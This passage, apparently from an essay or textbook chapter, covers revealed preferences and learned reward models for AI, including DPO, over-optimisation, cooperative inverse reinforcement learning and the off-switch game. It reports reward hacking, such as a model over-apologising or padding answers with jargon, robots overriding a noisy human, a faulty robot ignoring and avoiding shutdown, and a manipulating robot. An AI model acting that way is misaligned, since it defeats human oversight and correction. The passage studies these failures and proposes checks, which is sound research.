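All four models imply that she considers a missed disease at least twice as bad as needless treatment. They also imply that she would want to treat a patient whose true risk was 0.4 and wait with one whose risk was 0.05. They give different answers for a patient at 0.15, and the analyst should report that difference instead of averaging the four thresholds. He should also add a margin for chance to each estimate, because there are only twenty patients.

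Evans and colleagues similarly keep several explanations of a walk and give each a probability. Their method produces a single forecast, which is convenient for someone who has to act, but the forecast depends on the prior probability of each explanation. Reporting only the conclusions common to all the models avoids these priors, but the analyst still has to choose the models, and if he included the anti-rational doctor, they would have almost no conclusions in common.

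Further evidence can rule out some of the models. If the hospital asked the doctor to write down her probability for each patient and her figures were accurate, the analyst could drop the second and third models. The remaining models would imply that she considers a missed disease between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as needless treatment. To narrow that range further, he would need to change her default.

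## Judging whether choices show what people value

A woman sets out for a vegetarian café but ends up with a doughnut. An analyst who knew her utilities, her beliefs and how she discounts the future might be able to predict every meal she eats. But he couldn't tell a friend whether to lead her past the doughnut shop or around it, because she chooses the café when she plans the walk and the doughnut when she reaches the shop, and predicting both choices doesn't show which one reflects what she values.

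### What economists mean by a preference

Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson based the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. The modern philosophical version of his view is that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2016) call this behaviourism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences, like electrons, are real even though we can't observe them directly.

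The main objection to behaviourism, made by philosophers such as Daniel Hausman, is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An analyst who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about his next meal. Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they can't choose, such as who wins an election.

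Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. As Beck reports, she requires the description to fit what the person believes about the option and to include any perceived feature that would change the person's choice. On this account, Sam chose "a spoonful of what seems to be avocado". The description can leave out the colour of the bowl, which makes no difference to him.

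Beck objects that Thoma still relies on information about Sam's preferences under another name, because the features that would change Sam's choice are the ones he cares about. A behaviourist could answer that an analyst can identify those features by watching what Sam picks when they change. The disagreement then matters little to someone estimating utilities, who has to find out what Sam believed whoever is right.

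### Manners and commitments

Even if behaviourists are right about the word "preference", people may not be better off with what they choose. The economist Amartya Sen argued this in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", in which two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the small one, the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he has.

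Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If the first boy had felt sympathy, the other's pleasure would have added to his own, and he would have been content with the small apple. His anger suggests that he would have chosen the small apple from commitment, acting on a principle while expecting to be worse off. His choice would then have shown what he thought was right, but not which apple he wanted.

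In a 1973 paper, Sen made a similar point about social norms with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither betrays than if both do. If a norm of loyalty keeps them both silent, they act like people who care about each other's sentences. An analyst would then infer a concern for others that they may not have.

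The analyst could try to fix this by treating "taking the small apple" and "being given the small apple" as different options. But the boy never chooses what someone else gives him, so his choices would no longer help a parent decide which apple to hand him.

### Comparisons that hold in every condition

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, see this as a general problem. If an option's description includes everything about the situation, each option is available in only one decision, so a choice gives little guidance about other decisions. They therefore separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner should ignore, such as the time of the decision or which option is the default. Hunger isn't an ancillary condition, because it affects how much someone enjoys the food no matter who chooses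 it.

They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available, in any condition. Suppose the woman could also have a stale sandwich:

| Available | Her choice at home | Her choice at the doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Café, doughnut | Café | Doughnut |
| Café, sandwich | Café | Café |
| Doughnut, sandwich | Doughnut | Doughnut |
| All three | Café | Doughnut |

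She unambiguously chooses both the café and the doughnut over the sandwich, but neither over the other. By this criterion, her friend would be right to keep her away from the sandwich but has no reason to choose a route that avoids the doughnut shop.

The criterion never ranks options in a cycle. If she unambiguously chose the café over the doughnut, the doughnut over the sandwich and the sandwich over the café, she could not pick anything when all three were available, because each would lose to another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs of options without sometimes contradicting her choices. If she does not unambiguously choose x over y, she has picked y at least once when x was available, and that choice would be a mistake under any criterion that ranks x above y.

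When irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, the criterion gives a range of prices. If a shopper would pay at most 12 euros for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number and 20 euros after thinking of a high one, then buying it is unambiguously better than not buying it below 12 euros and unambiguously worse above 20. Between those prices, the criterion doesn't rank the two options. As the influence of the irrelevant number shrinks, the range narrows towards the single price of standard theory.

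Bernheim and Rangel admit that an analyst who counted every conceivable situation might find almost no unambiguous choices. They therefore allow the analyst to exclude some situations, such as those in which someone has confused or manipulated the chooser. But the analyst can't work out from choices alone which situations to exclude. Some people would exclude the woman's choice at the shop because temptation distorts it, while others would exclude her choice at home because she can't properly appreciate a doughnut from there.

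The criterion can also give the wrong answer. If Sen's first boy chooses between the apples only when he is with a friend, and always takes the small one, he unambiguously chooses it over the large one. A parent who followed the criterion would then give him the small apple, even though he wants the large one.

### Preferences adapted to poor options

Imagine a man who uses a wheelchair and lives in a town where the only cinema is up a flight of stairs. Over the years he has lost interest in films. When the cinema holds a screening on the ground floor, he stays at home. His beliefs are accurate and his choices are consistent, so an analyst would correctly estimate that he places little value on going to the cinema.

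Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Adaptive preferences can also prolong the conditions that produced them. If the town uses the man's choices to decide whether a lift is worth the money, it will not build one, and he will have no reason to regain his interest.

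The town could install a lift anyway and see whether he starts going. If he does, and says he is glad of it, that is some evidence that his earlier choices understated what films could add to his life. But his new preference has also adapted to his circumstances. If he never goes, he may have found something he likes better.

### Preferences that change with the choice

In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each of them choose between two, and then asked them to rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. This suggests that choosing something makes people like it more.

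Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the ratings could shift this way even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose people give two mugs the same rating, but each person slightly prefers one and then chooses it. When they rate the mugs again, some of these small preferences show up as higher ratings for the chosen mug. A fairer test compares these people with others who rate the mugs twice before choosing.

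If choosing does change preferences, asking people whether they endorse their choices is a weaker test of whether they chose well. For example, a student might value medicine and law equally, at 5 each, but in ten years value whichever she picked at 8 and the other at 3. She would be equally glad of either choice, so an adviser could recommend either career and later cite her satisfaction as proof of good advice.

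### Options that a person cannot rank

Everything so far assumes that the person can compare her options. Now consider a woman who has to choose between a research post abroad and a teaching post near her parents. She can rank them by what they would do for her career and by what they would do for her family, but has no settled way to weigh one against the other:

| Job | Utility for career | Utility for family |
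|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 | 3 |
| Research, with slightly better terms | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Teaching | 4 | 8 |

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one job to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher number. She therefore prefers the improved research offer to the original one, but cannot rank either against teaching.

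Someone who can't choose between a research job and a teaching job may be indifferent, or she may have two utility functions that rank the jobs differently. If she is indifferent, any improvement to the research job will make her prefer it, whereas with two functions a small improvement leaves her undecided. An analyst can therefore tell the two cases apart by improving one job slightly and asking her again, provided he lets her answer that she can't choose.

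With three or more options, the analyst also needs a rule for which ones she would keep. Suppose a third job scores 7 for both career and family. One rule keeps every option that no other beats on both functions, so it keeps all three jobs. Another keeps only options that score highest on at least one function, so it drops the third job, which many people would consider a good compromise. Benavoli and colleagues use both rules. In a simulation with 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered the ranking given by each of two hidden utility functions, but not the functions' exact values.

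Most surveys force people to choose. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that someone forced to choose might weigh her two utility functions slightly differently each time. Suppose the weight she puts on her career is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At the mean weight, research scores 6.6 and teaching 5.6. She picks research whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84 percent of the time.

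Suppose she is now offered research or an office job that scores 8 for career and 2 for family. The office job also scores 5.6 at her average weight, but she picks research every time because it is better on both counts. Her choices vary only where there is a trade-off, so an analyst who assumed one utility function and a constant noise scale would wrongly conclude that she likes teaching much more than the office job.

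This matters when an AI assistant has to decide whether to act or to ask her first. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, an assistant that is certain of a person's utilities never defers to her if her choices look noisy, because it expects her to make mistakes. Forcing a rational person to choose between options she can't compare can therefore make her look unreliable enough to overrule. If she can say that two options are incomparable, and she makes no real mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than acting without asking. But this doesn't help her decide which job to take.

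### What scrolling shows

Social media companies have a lot of data on what people do in the moment, and much less on what they would want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that tries to maximise its users' utility but observes only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so they may spend a long time on the platform and get little from it.

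A simplified example shows how this can happen. A woman opens an app to read messages from friends, which are worth 10 to her. After that, each post she scrolls through costs her 1 in wasted time. She decides calmly whether to open the app, but once she is on it, impulse decides whether she goes on to another post:

| Chance of going on after each post | Average number of posts per visit | Value of a visit to her |
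|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 92% | 11.5 | −1.5 |

As the company makes the posts harder to resist, engagement rises from 1 to 4 to 9 posts, while each visit becomes worth less to her. At 92 percent, opening the app is no longer worthwhile and she quits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement also climbs steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

More engagement can be good for the user. If the company instead made each post worth 0.5 to her, a visit with four posts would be worth 12, and she would be right to stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues characterise the kinds of content for which raising engagement fails to raise utility. The company can't tell from visit length alone which kind it has.

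In a Twitter experiment published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what users engaged with and what they said they wanted. The platform's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge on a real platform, but weaker evidence about what is good for users, because people may also misreport what they want. When the researchers ranked posts by stated preference instead, they found less hostility but a possible increase in echo chambers.

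### Whether AI should aim at preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI, so better data on preferences would not resolve their objection. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the approach they criticise as three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists of maximising preference satisfaction, and that aligning AI with data about preferences is a sound way to make it safe.

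Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first assumption, arguing that preferences leave out much of what values mean and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable. For example, two people might both give breaking a promise a utility of −20, one because she thinks it wrong and the other because he fears getting caught. They also dispute the second assumption, arguing that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A doctor who requires a higher probability of disease to treat uninsured patients than insured ones can satisfy all of its axioms, and an AI system that learned her utilities perfectly would discriminate in the same way.

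They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that all stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards. A medical system would then treat patients by the standards of good medicine, regardless of the doctor's own utilities.

Benavoli and colleagues mention this criticism and say they do not fully endorse the utilitarian assumption that AI should maximise human preferences. They keep preferences as the target but weaken the axioms, so that people can have incomplete preferences and some requirements can take absolute priority over others. This accommodates incommensurable values but doesn't resolve the doctor example, because every utility function in a set can be discriminatory.

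Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal also has a problem, because people would bring their existing preferences to the negotiation. The man who has lost interest in films might not ask for a lift during the negotiation either. Some standards would also have to settle questions that people's choices leave open. If the woman asks an assistant at home to keep her away from doughnuts, and then asks it at the shop door to order one, its designers must already have decided which request it should follow.

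## Using learned utilities to train and guide AI systems

Suppose an assistant drafts 100 replies to a message and sends the one with the highest estimated utility. Assume that the drafts' true utilities and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen draft's estimated utility is about 3.5 above the mean, but its true utility is only about 1.8 above the mean. The errors average zero over all the drafts, but a draft with a large positive error is more likely to be chosen.

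A system that optimises a learned utility function selects for options whose utility the function overestimates. An analyst who uses the function only to forecast choices doesn't have this problem, because errors in the forecast don't affect what people do.

The winning draft is still better than average here because the errors are random. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error can be harmless, for example if it adds the same constant to every output's score. An error is dangerous when it favours the behaviour that optimisation produces. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language model trained using an estimate that had accidentally come to score apologies highly. The model apologised more and more, and the training collapsed.

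### Reward models and the logit rule

To train a language model on human preferences, engineers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a network, called a reward model, that gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give the usual likelihood, the Bradley–Terry model. It is the logit choice rule with two options:

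P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/σ))

The limits of logit estimates therefore apply here too. The comparisons determine rewards only as multiples of σ, which engineers can set to 1. Adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities, so the comparisons can't show whether a good poem written for one prompt is worth more than a good recipe written for another.

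The next step is to train the language model to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β × (divergence of the policy from a reference model)

The reference model is usually the language model before this training, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to discounting. The objective is the same as the regularised decision-maker's, with the reference model as the default and β in place of σ. The penalty for leaving the default was a claim about how the doctor decides, but here engineers impose it on the model being trained, and it implies nothing about the people who compared the answers.

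The best policy π is therefore

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. With σ at 1, this leaves

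P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))]))

Engineers can now fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. The policy still contains an estimate of people's utilities, which can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model's.

### Low and high β

Suppose that 89 percent of the reference model's answers are ordinary, 10 percent are careful, and 1 percent apologise instead of answering. Their true utilities are 0, 2 and −3, but the reward model gives the apologies +3. The best policies for different values of β are as follows:

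| β | Careful answers | Apologies | Average estimated reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 23% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 39% | 2.22 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 84% | 2.84 | −2.22 |

A high β keeps the policy close to the reference model, so it gains little from the comparisons. As β falls, the estimated reward keeps rising, but the true utility peaks at a β of about 1 and then drops, which is called over-optimisation.

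In direct preference optimisation, β sets how far each comparison moves the policy. If people prefer one answer to another 80 percent of the time, the implied reward difference is 1.39. The policy's odds of giving the preferred answer over the other must then rise by a factor of exp(1.39/β), which is 4 when β is 1 and about a million when β is 0.1.

No value of β is safe in every setting. If the people comparing answers were less consistent, the estimated reward differences would be smaller, and the same β would keep the policy closer to the reference model.

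### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers can't ask people about every answer, so they often use a large "gold" reward model in place of people and train smaller reward models on the preference labels it produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in 2022 and, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score.

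*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures how this depends on the amount of data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may diverge from the reference model. This explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

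The square root of K makes sense if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best policy for a given β then raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of K = s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2K). Because of the log M term, more data raises the limit on performance only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only 41 percent.

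Over-optimisation can begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model in legal reasoning using a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. In a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had got wrong before. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

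At step 45, the logged divergence from the reference model was only about 0.007. This is not much reassurance, because the figure may be an average per token, as such logged values often are, and would then add up over a long answer.

Updating the reward model during training may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly corrected a reward model that predicted only an expert model's scores. Each correction worked, but over-optimisation returned within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

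The choice of default also matters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model with a reward for randomness alone, which is equivalent to a default that makes every string of text equally likely. Training was stable with a reference model but fragile without one. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at divergences that had caused no immediate collapse in either a smaller or a larger model.

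The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the reward implied by direct preference optimisation also departs from what people want when the policy moves far from the reference model, sometimes during the first pass through the training data.

Most of this evidence is limited because the gold model is also an estimate. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with human choices in 75 percent of validation comparisons. A policy could therefore score well on the gold model and still disappoint people, and these experiments would not detect the failure.

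### Systems that remain uncertain

A system could instead keep track of every utility function that might be right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so a robot that learns its owner wants coffee tries to get coffee for her instead of wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about the reward function.

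The game also changes how the human should behave. Suppose she makes two office items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with a uniform prior then infers that a paperclip is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

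People who know that a system is learning from them have a reason to make choices that teach it. An analyst who treats a choice meant to teach as an ordinary choice would conclude that the person making it values paperclips and staples equally.

Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse, the robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Switching off is worth 0. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Carrying it out has an expected value of 4. If she knows which case it is and never makes mistakes, waiting for her is worth 8, because she blocks the plan only when it is bad. If she follows the logit rule, waiting is worth less:

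| Her noise scale σ | Value of waiting for her | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | Waits |
| 5 | 7.0 | Waits |
| 10 | 5.4 | Waits |
| 20 | 3.9 | Carries out the plan |

A robot that was certain the plan was worth 4 would gain nothing by waiting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it would have a reason to override her unless she were perfectly rational. Overriding is sometimes right, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain would defer so often that it would be inefficient.

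In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated robots that learn a person's utilities from comparisons. In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 noisy preferences and then had to act, do nothing or defer to the person. Robots that used only the most probable utility function never deferred, while robots that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes did. A penalised estimate is also a single most probable function, so it gives a robot no reason to defer, however well the penalty is chosen. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, if deferring lowers utility.

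### When the reason to defer disappears

The robot's reason to wait depends on its model of the woman's decisions. If she never makes mistakes but the robot thinks her σ is 20, it will carry out the plan and get 4 on average instead of 8.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can also make a robot ignore an instruction to shut down. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, a sign error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ, so the risky action seems to be worth 2 or 54, both better than 1. Nothing the robot could learn about θ would then change its choice, so it ignores the instruction, even though it may be very unsure about θ.

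The result is a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most the human can gain is 2. If the robot's programming forces it to obey the shutdown instruction, she can get 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where she can give that instruction if it can.

Defenders of the cooperative approach could reply that a robot should also be uncertain about its formula. Carey answers that being uncertain about everything that could matter is computationally intractable, so designers will need shortcuts, any of which could contain an error. I find this a convincing argument for a separate off switch, although we can't tell from the example how often such errors would occur.

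Uncertainty about the human can even encourage manipulation. In an example from *Human Control* (2023), someone wants one of three things, and a robot can manipulate her so that she asks for a different one. The robot can work out what she wanted if it has the right model of how the manipulation changes her request, but with the wrong model the average result is −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing what she asks is worth 2/3 with either model.

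### Choosing what to ask

A system that is uncertain can ask questions, and some are much more useful than others. A common rule is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the utilities were known)

Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits. Suppose the analyst thinks the woman who usually rides the bus to the park is equally likely to like the ride or the park. Asking which trip she would take today gains nothing, because the bus has a 73 percent chance under both explanations. Asking what she would do after the bus and the tram swapped routes gains 0.41 bits, because the bus then has a 73 percent chance under one explanation and a 5 percent chance under the other. A question with two answers that are equally likely under both explanations also gains nothing, although the analyst would be completely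 unsure what she would say.

The system also needs a way to identify the weak parts of its estimate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might always keep the cup upright but move it past a laptop at very different distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot names the uncertain feature and asks for more demonstrations.

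In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. Demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's attempt worsened it by 0.016. The differences were statistically clear but small. The robot also always named the right feature, which it might not do outside an experiment.

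Comparisons take less physical effort than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot starts from demonstrations and then asks people to choose between two movements. Its prior over feature weights keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features, is flat for neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. This prior amounts to a squared penalty with a different λ for each feature. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the robot automatically asks about them when it chooses questions by information gain.

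In simulations, this prior gave 13.0 percent more reward than the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3 percent more after 10. The largest advantage in any setting was 30.8 percent, after 4 questions. In a study with 12 people, the prior and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together.

But when only one feature was neglected, simulated results with explanations improved at first and then declined. People who attend only to the laptop don't show how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant similarly complained about not knowing how to prioritise the feature.

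These methods use a handful of features with one weight each. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, and keeping a distribution over all of them takes a lot of computation. A common alternative is to train several networks and see where their predictions differ. Zhou and Biyik represent the uncertainty in a space of 200 dimensions and update it after each answer without reprocessing earlier answers. Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, this was about five times faster than training five networks, and it predicted preferences at least as well.

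The main tests used artificial answers generated by the logit rule, so the decision model was correct by construction. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted them well, which they attribute to people having different preferences. Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour, since the policies from all the question-choosing methods performed about equally well.

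A question that teaches the system a lot may still miss the mistake that optimisation would exploit. If engineers compared random pairs of answers from the reference model in the apology example, only 2 percent of the pairs would include an apology. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore also ask about imagined behaviour that the reward model scores very highly. They choose each behaviour to maximise

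(usefulness of the question) + λ × log(probability of the behaviour)

The behaviour may be too strange for anyone to judge when λ is zero, and it is too ordinary to reveal mistakes when λ is high. In a navigation task with simulated users, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state before the agent acted, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75 percent of the time.

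### Checks before optimising an estimate

Several checks can find a bad estimate before a system acts on it:

1. Search for the outputs with the highest estimated reward and ask people to judge them. In the apology example, the first few would reveal the mistake.
2. Change superficial features and see whether the score rises. An answer shouldn't gain much from an extra apology, more jargon or 86 more words, which is how much longer the answers became in *Better Call Reward*.
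3. Compare the estimate with new human judgements of answers to the same prompt. Lowering β slightly helps only if the two have a positive covariance under the current policy. In the apology example, the covariance is 0.27 before training, 0.08 when β is 1 and −1.14 when β is 0.5, so a check before training is not enough. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* uses similar reasoning to judge reward models before training.
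4. Try several values of β and choose between them by human judgement, since the estimated reward will nearly always favour the lowest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests.
5. Fit several reward models that the data can't tell apart. Where they disagree about an action with serious consequences, the system should ask someone.
6. Make sure that people can stop the system by a route that doesn't depend on the estimate, and that the system can't gain by avoiding it.
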